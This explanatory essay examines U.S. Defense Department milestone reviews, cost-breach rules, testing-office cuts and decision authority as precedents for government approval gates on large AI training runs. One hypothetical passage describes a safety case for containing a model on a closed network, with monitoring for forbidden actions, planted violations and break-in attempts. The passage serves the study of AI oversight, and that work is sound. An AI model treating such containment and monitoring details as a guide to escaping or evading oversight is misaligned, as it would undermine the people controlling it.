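# Defense acquisition milestone reviews, waivers and cost-breach rules as precedents for AI scaling gates

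## How the Pentagon approves weapons programs, and what an AI scaling gate is

The United States Department of Defense buys its weapons through a staged process called the Defense Acquisition System. A large program may not move from one stage to the next until a named official approves the move in writing. Each point that requires this approval is an acquisition gate. The three main gates are Milestone A, which lets a program mature its technology; Milestone B, which lets it begin full engineering development; and Milestone C, which lets it begin production. A separate law, the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, requires the department to tell Congress when a program's costs grow past set limits.

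The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the department plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion to develop and buy its costliest weapons. Major programs now take more than twelve years on average to deliver a first capability. Since September 2025 the department has also used the title "Department of War" under an executive order, but its statutory name is still the Department of Defense.

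A government that built very advanced AI could set similar gates for itself, allowing no larger training run until a named official accepts the evidence that the run is safe. Nobody has decades of experience with such a rule for AI, but the Pentagon has used one for weapons for more than half a century.

### Where the system came from

In May 1969, Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard set up the Defense Systems Acquisition Review Council, a standing panel of senior officials. It reviewed each major weapons program before the program started, before full-scale development and before production. The council advised the Secretary or his deputy, who made the decision. Today's milestones descend from those three reviews.

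The Defense Department set up Packard's reviews itself. In 1982 Congress added an outside check, a reporting law known as Nunn-McCurdy after its sponsors, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy. The House Armed Services Committee still called the acquisition process "broken" in its report on the defense bill for fiscal year 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to the system. The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 created a Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation to set guidance on cost estimates, as well as directors for developmental testing and systems engineering. It also required periodic assessments of whether the technology in major programs was mature.

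Reform has continued almost without pause since then. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) traces the latest round to executive orders of April 2025 and two bills in Congress. The department is still making many of the resulting changes to offices and titles.

### Which programs count as major

The milestone statutes and the Nunn-McCurdy Act apply to a "major defense acquisition program". Under the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*, in the text current in June 2026, a program is major if the Secretary of Defense designates it as major, or if the Secretary estimates that it will eventually need either

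- more than $1 billion for research, development, test and evaluation, or
- more than $4.5 billion for procurement, counting all planned versions.

Both figures are in fiscal year 2024 dollars. The definition leaves out highly sensitive classified programs and several categories of faster or software-based acquisition, however much they cost.

Congress set these thresholds in December 2025, replacing the old figures of $300 million and $1.8 billion in fiscal year 1990 dollars, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) puts the old thresholds at $525 million and $3.065 billion in fiscal year 2020 dollars, using the department's conversion. The first threshold has nearly doubled from that level, which is more than four years of price growth would explain. A missile that needed $800 million of development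 and $3 billion of production would have counted as major before the amendment, but now counts only if the Secretary designates it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) therefore expects fewer programs to face the stricter requirements. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code also lets the Secretary adjust the amounts for rising prices after notifying the armed services committees.

GAO's 2026 assessment covers 75 major programs. They include submarines, satellites, a bomber's new engines and the Sentinel intercontinental missile.

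### Who does what

Four parties matter, and three of them belong to the same department.

The program office runs the program day to day. A program manager, who may be a military officer or a civil servant, leads a staff of engineers, cost analysts, contracting officers and test specialists. The office prepares much of the evidence that the reviewers later read.

The military service (the Army, Navy or Air Force) wants the weapon and will operate it. Program managers report to a more senior official who oversees a group of related programs. Traditionally this was the program executive officer, but since the latest reforms it is the portfolio acquisition executive. That official reports to the service's acquisition executive.

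The Secretary's office ranks above the services. Its Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment is by law the department's chief acquisition officer, and its cost analysts work outside the services' chains of command. The milestone decision authority is the official who may approve a program's entry into its next phase. Depending on the program, this official can be the Under Secretary or someone inside the service.

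Congress writes the statutes, appropriates the money each year and receives reports, but it does not approve programs at any milestone. At Milestone A, for example, the milestone decision authority must send the defense committees a written record of the decision within 15 days after approval, so the program may already be under way when the committees learn of it.

### One missile, from idea to production

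Suppose the Navy wants a new anti-ship missile. It expects to spend $1.5 billion on development and $6 billion on 3,000 missiles, or $2 million apiece. Either total alone makes the program major. The program must follow Instruction 5000.85, the Department of Defense's (2020) rulebook for major capability acquisition.

Before the milestones, officials decide whether the Navy needs new hardware at all, since a change in training or strategy might fill the gap. The department calls this the Materiel Development Decision. If officials choose hardware, analysts compare the candidates, such as a new design and an upgrade of an existing missile, on effectiveness, risk and lifetime cost. The contracts at this stage are for studies. The Navy also picks a program manager and opens a program office.

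**Milestone A.** The U.S. Code defines Milestone A approval as a decision to enter "technology maturation and risk reduction". It lets the program office move from studies to prototype contracts, paid for from the research, development, test and evaluation account. Two companies might each build and fly a trial version of the missile's seeker, the part that finds the target. The Navy uses the results to refine its requirements, and engineers hold a preliminary design review to judge whether the basic design can meet the need within the planned cost and schedule. The milestone decision authority must state in writing that he or she considered a list of factors before approving, and keep the records behind the decision.

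The release of the request for proposals, which invites companies to bid for the development contract, is another decision point before Milestone B. The Congressional Research Service counts it among the critical points in the process because the requirements on which companies bid have to be firm by then. A program may also satisfy the Milestone B requirements at this point, in which case the later review deals with whatever has changed significantly since, according to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guidance site run by the department's Defense Acquisition University. The real choice can therefore come before the formal gate.

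Most programs formally begin at **Milestone B**, and many never pass through Milestone A. Approval moves the missile into engineering and manufacturing development and commits the resources for that phase's contracts. Before signing, the milestone decision authority must consider a list of matters set by statute, such as funding and technical risk. The Navy can then award the development contract, the largest part of its $1.5 billion. The winning company turns a prototype into a complete missile that a factory can build repeatedly, and government testers fire it. The money still comes from the research account.

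**Milestone C** approval allows production to begin on a small scale. An early batch of perhaps 100 missiles lets the manufacturer prove its production line and gives testers production missiles to fire under combat-like conditions. The milestone decision authority must separately approve full-rate production, after enough operational testing has been done and the manufacturer has shown control of its processes.

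The source of a program's money also usually changes after Milestone C, when the program starts to draw on procurement appropriations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains. Congress generally applies a "full funding" rule to those appropriations: if the Navy orders 400 missiles in a year, Congress provides the whole cost of the 400 in that year, even though the work will take longer. The department can usually sign contracts against the money for three years. Some programs receive procurement money before Milestone C, and Congress can fund long-lead components well ahead of the weapon that will contain them. These exceptions affect how strictly the milestone controls spending.

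Congress appropriates the money, and the milestone approval allows the program office to commit it to the next phase. The missile program can stall without either. After the last gate, the Navy still has to operate, repair and eventually retire what it bought, which the Congressional Research Service says can account for up to 70 percent of a weapon's lifetime cost. The gates come early, when the department has spent comparatively little and is about to commit much more.

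### The baseline

At Milestone B the milestone decision authority also approves the program's baseline, which is the set of cost, schedule and performance figures the program is measured against from then on. The program manager signs it too. For the missile, the baseline might be $2 million per missile, first delivery to the fleet in 2034 and a range of 500 miles.

The department may revise a baseline, so a program can have both an original baseline and a current one. Suppose a redesign pushes the missile to $2.5 million and the department adopts that as the current baseline. The price then rises to $2.7 million. Leaving inflation aside, the missile is 8 percent over its current baseline and 35 percent over its original one. The Nunn-McCurdy thresholds refer to both because, if only the current baseline counted, revising it could erase a program's overrun.

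Congress follows these figures through Selected Acquisition Reports, which the department must send every year for major programs. The department must also send one for any quarter in which a program's cost rises by at least 15 percent or a major milestone is delayed by at least six months.

### The AI scaling gate

A state artificial general intelligence (AGI) project is a government-run or government-directed effort to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. It would advance largely through training runs, in which thousands of processors adjust a model's internal values until it performs well on vast amounts of data. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, and developers cannot reliably predict every new ability before training and testing a model.

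A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British operators of offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants must write them. An AI scaling gate combines a safety case with a Pentagon-style approval. The project may not start a larger training run, or deploy a model more widely, until a named official accepts its safety case.

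Suppose a national laboratory has a model that serves 300 researchers on a closed network, and it wants to train a successor with ten times the computing power. Its director submits a safety case whose main claim is that the new model cannot get out of the closed network, or do serious damage inside it, during training and testing. That claim depends on several smaller ones: the network has no outside connection, monitoring software catches forbidden actions, and staff will halt the run if interim tests show certain dangerous skills. As evidence, the director attaches the results of attempted break-ins, the share of deliberately planted violations that the monitors caught, and measurements from smaller training runs. An official outside the laboratory reviews the safety case and accepts or rejects it in writing, and the run may not start until the official accepts it. If the laboratory later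 wants to open the successor to 50,000 government employees, it needs a new safety case and a second approval, because both the use and the setting have changed.

Defense acquisition is an informative precedent for gates on a state AGI project because the state is both builder and judge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, licenses reactors that other organisations build and want to run. The Secretary of Defense oversees both the people who want a weapon and the people who may refuse it, and the head of a state AGI project's parent department would be in much the same position. Both would also decide under pressure from rivals. The Pentagon's main acquisition directive makes delivery "at the speed of relevance" an overarching policy, and GAO treats slow delivery as a danger when adversaries are quick to exploit new technology. An official who holds up a program for another year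 of testing has to answer that argument, as would anyone who held up a training run. Weapons reviewers mostly weigh cost, schedule and performance, so their history is better evidence on whether officials enforce a gate against their own institution than on whether they could judge a safety case well. There is a long written record on enforcement: signed baselines, decision memoranda, reports to Congress and 24 annual GAO assessments. The record still has gaps. GAO had to rely partly on Selected Acquisition Reports from December 2023 for its 2026 assessment, because the department had not issued a comprehensive set for fiscal year 2024.

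## What a milestone review examines

Before an official signs the Milestone B approval for the Navy's anti-ship missile, the program office spends many months writing plans and estimates, and specialists at several levels comment on them. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015) traced this process through programs that had passed a milestone since 2010 and measured how much work it took.

### From the program office to the decision

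The department's rules at the time listed 49 "information requirements" for Milestone B, each of them a subject that a program had to cover in writing. Forty-four applied again at Milestone C. One document could cover several requirements, and some requirements applied only to certain programs: a satellite program, for example, had to assess the debris it might leave in orbit. The missile's main documents would include

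- an acquisition strategy, which explains how the Navy plans to develop and buy the missile
- a technology readiness assessment, which rates how far engineers have proven each critical technology
- cost estimates, including one from analysts outside the Navy
- a test plan, with its schedule and resources
- a plan for supporting the missile once the fleet has it.

GAO found that a program office's documents could go through as many as eight levels of review before the final decision. Officials at each level generally had to approve a document before it moved to the next, and specialists in fields such as testing, engineering and cost also commented. An Air Force acquisition strategy could pass through 56 offices, some more than once, and took over a year on average to complete. Program managers also briefed many of the same officials in person. Nine programs that had recently gone through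 Milestone B gave an average of 55 briefings each over about a year and a half.

A technology readiness assessment had a shorter route. If the missile's seeker was new, the program office rated its maturity, taking into account the conclusions of an independent expert panel. The program executive officer reviewed and approved the rating, and a service-level expert then reviewed it again. Research and engineering officials in the Secretary's office made their own assessment. The milestone decision authority then either let the program into full development or held it back until the technology matured. The reviews alone took seven months on average, partly because reviewers at every level could raise new questions that the program office had to settle.

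Some comments conflicted, and program officials told GAO they spent a great deal of time reconciling them. They also complained that staff reviewers wanted far more detail than the reviewers' own superiors did. The department's head of systems engineering had issued guidance asking for short, specific engineering plans, yet one Navy program's plan grew from 100 pages to 243 as reviewers added to it. Some senior officials defended the staff reviews because they ensured a document was adequate before an executive read it.

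The review ends with an acquisition decision memorandum, in which the milestone decision authority records the decision and any directions to the program. An official who has doubts about a program can approve it and attach instructions in the memorandum.

### What the law requires at Milestone B

The department's own rules create many of these documents. The statute is much shorter. Under the U.S. Code, the milestone decision authority must "ensure" three things before approving a program at Milestone B:

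- There is enough information about the program to justify starting full development.
- The program has made appropriate trade-offs among cost, schedule, technical feasibility and performance, so that the weapon is affordable both per unit and over its lifetime.
- There are sound plans for getting from development to production.

The head of the military department and the chief of the service must both agree with the trade-offs, so either can block the approval. For the missile, these officials are the Secretary of the Navy and the Chief of Naval Operations.

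The official must also confirm having "considered" a list of factors. Congress cut the list from fifteen to fourteen in December 2025, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. It removed the question of whether the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which assists the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had done its work on the program, including an analysis of the operational requirements. The same law stopped the council from validating the services' requirements, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary* calls that validation "bureaucratic".

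Two of the remaining factors concern engineering: whether the program has had a preliminary design review and a formal assessment after it, and whether its technology has worked in a "relevant environment". For the seeker, that might mean a test in flight over the sea instead of on a laboratory bench.

Four factors deal with money: affordability compared with other ways of doing the same job, reasonable estimates of lifetime cost and schedule, a unit cost and first-delivery date for the baseline, and the prospect of enough funding. Two more concern whether the department has looked at alternatives, including products already on the market.

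Another four cover support after delivery, such as repair work and the technical data needed for it. The last two are compliance with all relevant department policies and, for ships, with a separate statute on naval vessels.

The statute requires the official to "ensure" that three broad conditions are met, but only to "consider" other facts. Suppose the missile's seeker has only worked on the bench. On a plain reading, the official can consider that fact, record having done so, and approve the missile anyway, provided the three conditions are met. Those conditions use words such as "sufficient", "appropriate" and "sound", which leave the official a lot of discretion. Until December 2024, when Congress changed the rule, the official had to certify specified conditions or waive them.

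The rules on written records and the 15-day notice to the defense committees are the same as at Milestone A. Any of the committees can then ask for an explanation or for the underlying documents.

Approval is also reversible. The program manager must immediately tell the milestone decision authority about any change that alters the basis for the decision or takes the program significantly away from the material the official saw, for example if the seeker fails its flight tests a year later. The official may then rescind Milestone B approval if it is no longer valid. This safeguard has two weak points. It relies on program managers to report bad news about their own programs, and it doesn't require the official to rescind an approval that is no longer valid.

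### Milestones A and C

The U.S. Code's section on Milestone A has a similar structure. The official must ensure that there is enough information to begin reducing technical risk, that early trade-offs leave room for later choices, and that there are sound plans for reaching full development. Congress's 2024 rewrite set seven factors for this milestone, including a plan to reduce each identified risk and enough resources to complete the phase. It also dropped the requirement that the service's secretary and military chief agree with the trade-offs. The Milestone A section also has no clause on rescinding approval.

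The U.S. Code section on Milestone C requires much less, although for the missile this milestone opens the way to $6 billion of production, four times the cost of development. The section lists no factors to consider and nothing for the official to ensure before approval. It requires only a brief report to the defense committees within 15 days after approval, covering the service's cost and schedule estimates, the independent estimates, the production risks and whether developmental testing was sufficient.

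Other rules fill part of the gap. Defense Department policy requires many of the same documents at Milestone C, the production decision, as at Milestone B. The U.S. Code's *Independent technical risk assessments* requires the Secretary of Defense to conduct or approve an assessment before Milestone B and again before initial or full-rate production. The assessment must identify any critical technology or manufacturing process that has not yet worked in a relevant environment.

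### What the paperwork costs

Congress asked GAO to look for steps in the acquisition process that added little or no value. In 2014 GAO sent questionnaires to 26 program managers whose programs had completed a Milestone B or C review since January 2010, and 24 answered. GAO asked the managers to rate the value of each information requirement and each review, and to report how much time both had taken. Forty other respondents, including senior service officials and offices under the Secretary, also rated the requirements. GAO also collected data from 15 programs on how long the whole process took, and studied four programs closely. It cautioned that its samples could not represent all major programs.

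On average, programs took over two years to complete the requirements for their latest milestone. A single requirement took about a year, half of it for writing and half for review. The writing alone took 5,600 staff days per program, or about 24 people working full time for a year. Total staff time was higher, but program offices had no data on the hours that reviewers above them spent.

Respondents rated 24 of the 49 requirements as high value, 20 as moderate and five as less than moderate. They valued the acquisition strategy and the material on technology, cost and testing. The five lowest-rated requirements included a corrosion prevention plan and a plan for putting unique identification numbers on parts. One service acquisition executive saw no reason for program managers to write the numbering plan, since contractors already number the parts.

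Program managers rated the reviews even lower. They said review added high value to 10 percent of the documents, moderate value to 61 percent and less than moderate value to the other 29 percent. Two of the reviews in the lowest group took an average of ten months. The managers had an interest in lighter oversight, but the officials above them, up to the service acquisition executives, gave similar answers.

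The four programs in the case studies were an upgrade to the F-22 fighter and the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, both at Milestone B, and the P-8A patrol aircraft and the Paladin howitzer upgrade, both at Milestone C. Each needed about 24 months. Of the two programs that tracked staff time, one spent 3,800 staff days on its documents and the other spent 9,867. The F-22 program asked for waivers from 17 requirements and got two. Officials from several programs told GAO that completing a requirement was often easier than getting it waived.

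### Faster reviews

The Defense Department's first acquisition policy, issued in 1971, was seven pages long. The Air Force developed the F-16 fighter under those early rules. The program had few layers of review, and face-to-face program reviews replaced many formal reports.

GAO found a few classified programs that still worked in a similar way. Their program executive officers reported directly to a board of the service's secretary, military chief and acquisition executive, and the Pentagon's top acquisition official. The board had to agree unanimously, although the Pentagon official could override the others. Each program prepared one main plan, and experienced specialists checked it before the board met. Service officials told GAO that a decision usually took two months.

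The auditors also visited Boeing, Caterpillar, Cummins, Honda and Motorola Solutions. These companies wrote many of the same kinds of documents as the Pentagon, but senior managers approved only the few that made the business case, and lower-level managers approved the rest. One or two levels of review were enough, and a decision took from a few weeks to a few months. At Motorola Solutions, program staff sent their material about a week ahead and met the main decision-makers individually to settle remaining concerns. The final meeting typically lasted 30 minutes. Two of the companies had tried heavy inspection after things went wrong, but both gave it up because it was slow and turned staff against each other.

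The Pentagon could not simply copy commercial companies. A company loses sales when a product fails, so its managers have reason to report trouble early, and most of its products take less than five years to develop. Weapons take 10 to 15 years, their managers move on, and programs don't lose sales when they overrun. GAO concluded that the department needs oversight to provide the discipline that companies get from the market. The F-16 is also a favorable example, since the Air Force designed it to be a cheap fighter and improved its technology in small steps.

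The Defense Department accepted GAO's recommendations to cut unnecessary reviews and test a leaner process. By 2017 all three military departments were using an electronic system meant to get comments and approvals within 14 days, and the Army had found that it could eliminate 17 percent of its documentation requirements. Each military department also chose a program to pilot the leaner process, with the Navy choosing the MQ-25 carrier drone. As of September 2022 the pilots were still running, according to GAO, which expected full implementation to take several more years.

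### Whether heavy paperwork makes a strong gate

A bad program can still get through a process with 49 requirements and 56 reviewing offices if the documents don't affect the decision. One way to check whether they do is to imagine the worst plausible content for each document and ask whether the official would then refuse, delay or change the program.

If the technology assessment shows that the missile's seeker loses its target over rough water, the official has a reason to hold the program back. An independent estimate of $3 million per missile, when the Navy has budgeted for $2 million, might also force a change. If the plan for numbering parts were poor, somebody would rewrite it and the missile would go ahead on schedule. That plan may be useful to the people who run the Navy's warehouses, but it doesn't make the gate stronger.

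GAO's ratings separate these two groups only roughly. The survey asked how much each requirement helped the respondent's organisation play its part in the milestone decision, which differs slightly from whether the document could change that decision. Some low-rated subjects can also be serious. Corrosion, for example, affects the safety and availability of equipment, so a corrosion plan for a carrier aircraft might deserve more attention than busy managers gave it.

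The same test applies to the national laboratory's safety case. The results of the attempted break-ins and the share of planted violations that the monitors missed could change the official's mind, but a 200-page description of the laboratory's management structure probably could not. An official who judges a safety case by its length might still find the longer one more reassuring.

Documents that cannot stop a program can still be useful. Having to write a test plan makes the program office think about testing early, and a signed baseline gives Congress something to measure the program against years later. GAO accepted that individual requirements were often legitimate responses to real failures, but objected that together they took managers away from engineering and supervising contractors.

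GAO also observed that weapons programs had not significantly improved in cost and schedule as oversight grew. This is evidence against the idea that more paperwork means better control, though the same programs might have done worse with less oversight. The auditors suspected that part of the cause was incentives, such as funding that continued whether or not a program used it well.

The two years that programs spent on their documents measure delay, but a slow review process can still approve every program. GAO's survey cannot show how often reviews stopped a program, because it covered only current programs that had already completed a milestone review.

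## Who makes the milestone decision

All the documents for the Navy's missile eventually reach one person, the milestone decision authority. That official can approve the missile, attach conditions, refuse approval, or postpone the decision until the program office has fixed a problem. The official can also rescind a Milestone B approval later.

Deferring a production decision may do little to stop purchases. In operational tests in 2002, the Army's Patriot PAC-3 missile system failed to meet all of its key performance requirements, and the Pentagon deferred the decision on full-rate production. The Army kept buying missiles in two-year purchases. It still had no full-rate decision twelve years later, according to *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), an analysis by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The production decision for the LPD 17 class of amphibious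 ships slipped by nearly three years, and by the time the Pentagon cancelled the decision, the Navy had bought every ship in the class.

### From the Secretary's office to the services

Before 2016, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics typically decided Milestones A, B and C, and handed authority to the military service only after Milestone C, according to GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2019).

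Congress reversed this in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016. The chairmen of the two armed services committees feared that the military would lose its technological lead if the process stayed so slow. Under the U.S. Code's *Milestone decision authority*, the decision for any major program that reaches Milestone A after 1 October 2016 belongs to the service acquisition executive, the civilian who runs acquisition for the military department in charge of the program. For the missile, that would be the Assistant Secretary of the Navy for Research, Development and Acquisition.

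The Secretary of Defense may still choose someone else if

- the program addresses a joint requirement, meaning one that several services share
- a Defense Agency would manage the program best
- the program's unit cost has grown past one of the Nunn-McCurdy thresholds
- the program is critical to a major interagency requirement or technology effort, or has significant foreign partners
- the Secretary determines that another official would get the best results on cost, schedule and performance.

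The last exception is broad enough to cover almost any program, but the procedure favors the services. If the Secretary of the Navy asks to regain decision authority over the missile, the Secretary of Defense must answer within 180 days and explain a refusal to Congress, but he doesn't have to explain an approval. The U.S. Code also requires him to keep outside documentation "to an absolute minimum" on programs where the services make the milestone decisions, which limits what his own staff can learn about them.

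Once a program has breached its cost limits, the Secretary may return its milestone decisions to the service only in exceptional circumstances. Congress evidently saw a large overrun as a reason to trust the service less, but by the time a program breaches, the service may have already made the decisions that led to the overrun.

By March 2019 the services held milestone authority for 80 of 89 major programs. GAO found that only six of the 80 had started since the new rule took effect. The Secretary's office had given up authority over about 20 older programs after a separate review, and most of the others had presumably passed to the services as usual after Milestone C. The Under Secretary kept authority over the remaining nine, including the F-35 fighter, the Columbia-class submarine and the new presidential aircraft.

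The Secretary's office still advised on the programs it had given up, and the Under Secretary told GAO that she could intervene when she thought it necessary. The two sides disagreed about who was responsible for what, and GAO found that senior leaders had not resolved this. It recommended that they define the roles more clearly, and the department agreed.

The Secretary's office was also reorganizing during the transfer. In January 2018 the department split the old Under Secretary's job in two, as Congress had ordered. The new Under Secretary for Research and Engineering was to experiment and take risks, while the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment was to deliver weapons on time and keep risk down. Their offices were expected to shrink from a combined 516 authorized posts in February 2018 to 436 by September 2020. In March 2019 about 30 percent of the research and engineering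 posts were vacant, so the staff meant to check technical risk were short-handed just after the services had taken over most milestone decisions.

### The 2025–26 overhaul

In April 2025, Executive Order 14265 directed the department to write a plan for faster acquisition. Secretary Pete Hegseth presented the results in a speech at the National War College on 7 November 2025. He renamed the Defense Acquisition System the "Warfighting Acquisition System" and published a strategy and several memoranda. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said (Scanlon 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). He meant that the department would accept more failed or troubled programs so that troops could get new weapons sooner.

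A draft of the main memorandum, which Breaking Defense (2025) had obtained a few days earlier, required every process, board and review to justify its existence by showing how it sped up delivery. This test is hard for an acquisition gate to meet because a review looks like a delay on the day of the decision, even if it might save years of repairs by finding a faulty seeker before the Navy orders 3,000 missiles.

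The portfolio acquisition executive is the central figure in the new system. These executives decide how to trade cost, schedule and performance against one another, with speed as the priority. They can relax requirements through new "Capability Trade Councils", and they supervise the contracting officers. The military departments had 30 days to nominate portfolios and 60 days to submit a plan for moving all their major acquisition work into those portfolios within two years, according to *From DAS to WAS* (2025), the law firm Covington's account of the memorandum.

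Portfolio executives also supervise some of the people who produce the evidence for milestone decisions. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives them direct authority over testing and systems engineering staff. It also makes the technical experts who certify designs accountable to program leaders, and the department expects those experts to help reduce the testing that certification requires. The department also wants to examine how many milestone reviews it needs and use shared data to identify the programs that deserve senior attention.

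Under the strategy, the department also wants program leaders to stay in their jobs longer, which could improve decisions because more of them would still be there when the results became clear. But it also plans to seek cash awards for managers whose risks succeed, which would give managers another reason to want their programs to pass milestone reviews.

In December 2025, Congress put part of this into law in Title XVIII of the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act. Section 1801 directs the acquisition system to meet the armed forces' needs quickly and cost-effectively. Section 1802 writes the portfolio acquisition executive into statute, as Holland & Knight notes. The House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters* presents the new post as a way to speed up decisions by putting programs under a single executive. War on the Rocks, a national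 security publication, says that many of the act's reforms guide the department without changing its legal duties.

In the August 2025 text of the U.S. Code, which predates the act, the default milestone decision authority is the service acquisition executive, not the portfolio executive. The November memorandum kept the service acquisition executive in the chain, between the portfolio executives and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. The Assistant Secretary of the Navy would therefore normally make the formal decision on a new missile, while the portfolio executive would shape much of what the Assistant Secretary is asked to approve.

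Officials above the services still hold some power. A manager for critical major weapon systems, who reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, now oversees the Sentinel missile and a few other Air Force programs.

### The offices meant to be independent

The Assistant Secretary cannot personally check what a missile will cost or whether its seeker works, so other offices are supposed to do this independently of the program.

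A major program's independent cost estimate comes either from the Secretary's Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation or from the headquarters of the program's military department. An estimate can therefore count as independent if it comes from outside the program office but within the same military department, such as the Navy. The Department of War calls these estimates critical to a realistic baseline and admits that cost overruns happen too often.

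The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering conducts or approves the technical risk assessments that the law requires. Before 2018, the Secretary's office did not have to do this for every major program. By March 2019, the Under Secretary's staff had completed eight assessments and had let the Navy conduct a ninth, on its own infrared sensor, subject to the staff's approval. GAO noted that a working group was deciding when to delegate more assessments.

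**Operational testing.** Developmental tests check whether a design meets its specifications, and the manufacturer may run them on prototypes. Operational tests check whether production weapons work in realistic conditions. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from POGO, an advocacy group that monitors government, explains that the law bars the manufacturer from taking part in operational tests. Each service has its own operational testers. DOT&E oversees their test designs and reports the results to Congress.

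William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, called the testing office "the hammer" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. He argued that the services test thoroughly because they know the office will tell Congress if they don't. The milestone decision authority can approve a program over its testers' objections, but is less likely to do so if those objections will be public.

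### Cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and eliminate any work that the law did not require. Scanlon writes that the order reduced the office from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives a lower starting figure of 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, followed by 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare group fell from 19 posts to four and had only five by January.

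Hegseth expected his reorganization of the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, to save $300 million a year. In his memorandum, he blamed the office's redundant functions for slowing the delivery of weapons, according to the news report *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The Department of War's strategy is meant to leave fewer people managing tests and more people conducting them. It returns most test oversight to the services and keeps DOT&E oversight for the most critical programs.

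In its June 2026 review, GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left DOT&E less able to oversee testing. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. The department also disrupted their access to test data for about two months when it stopped work on a support contract.

These staff members warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A ship's captain can plan around the missile's seeker failing in heavy rain if testers have found the problem, but may otherwise discover it in battle. GAO identified this as a risk, not as something that had already happened, and much of its evidence came from people whose office had just lost most of its staff.

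The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The job cuts don't explain all of that drop. Scanlon reports that some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and that DOT&E decided it no longer needed to oversee others.

*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon's weapons testing office had removed all its public reports from its website. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them, although the law requires the office to post online the annual reports it sends to Congress. A defense official cited security, saying foreign adversaries could use AI tools to assemble the reports into a detailed profile of American weaknesses.

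The concern has some basis, since many harmless facts can add up to a sensitive one. But the collection included reports that had been public for years, and any serious adversary could have copied them long ago. Removing them now protects future findings more than old ones, and it keeps both from voters and outside experts. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the department had never given Congress an analysis to justify the reorganization (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

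### Whether testers cause the delays

Hegseth defends the cuts partly by arguing that the testing office, DOT&E, slows weapons down. DOT&E examined a similar complaint in 2014. It selected programs from its 320-program oversight list that had slipped by at least six months and had a full-rate production decision after 2000, excluding a few that would have required classified case studies. The remaining 115 programs had delays of six months to 15 years.

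The analysts sorted the causes into groups. Most programs had more than one cause, so the figures add up to more than 115.

| Cause of delay | Programs affected (of 115) |
|---|---|
| Tests revealed a performance problem that had to be fixed | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 |
| Problems in carrying out the tests | 26 |

Problems in carrying out the tests were the least common cause of delay, and all 26 programs that had them also had other problems. Equipment shortages were often to blame. The Navy accounted for 16 of the 26, largely because its testers couldn't get the ships or targets they needed, or the weapon itself. DOT&E concluded that defects found in testing delay programs, but that testing itself usually doesn't.

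The office was judging itself, so it had a stake in the result. It also chose the categories and assigned each program to them. But the analysts published a slide on each program, so others can check their judgments.

The method would have limits even if someone neutral had used it. It counts a delay only when a program slips from an earlier schedule, so if the testing office persuaded the Navy from the start to plan for two years of trials where one would do, the extra year would not count. The table also doesn't show how much delay each cause produced. A program that lost five years to bad software and two months to a missing target would appear once under each cause. Whether a performance problem "must be addressed" is also partly a matter of opinion, since a program manager might have been happy to deliver the missile and fix a minor fault later.

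The analysis is good evidence against the claim that troubled tests are the main reason weapons arrive late. It can't show that every test was worth its cost, or that DOT&E needed all its staff. To know how much time the 2025 cuts save, somebody would have to compare similar programs with and without close oversight, and count the faults found in each group after delivery.

### A decider inside the service or outside it

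Supporters of the newer system reasonably argue that it lets the person making the decision learn of problems sooner. A portfolio executive in charge of several missiles can hear about a failed seeker test the same afternoon, whereas under the old system an Under Secretary might have read about it months later, when the documents reached that office. An official close to the work can also settle a small trade-off, such as 20 miles less range for a simpler engine, before it becomes a large delay. Having one executive make the decision also makes it clear whom to blame.

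This executive has a conflict of interest because he or she works for the customer. The Navy asked for the missile, defended it in the budget and planned its future fleet around it. If the Assistant Secretary refuses Milestone B, colleagues may lose years of work, and the Navy may lose the money. Even an honest official would be tempted to read a doubtful test result generously.

Moving the decision up to the Secretary's office reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the Secretary wants new weapons too. Of the 115 delayed programs that DOT&E studied, 34 had a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach after 2000, and for most of that period the Under Secretary typically made the milestone decisions. Having a more distant official decide did not prevent serious overruns, though these figures don't show whether the services would have done better or worse.

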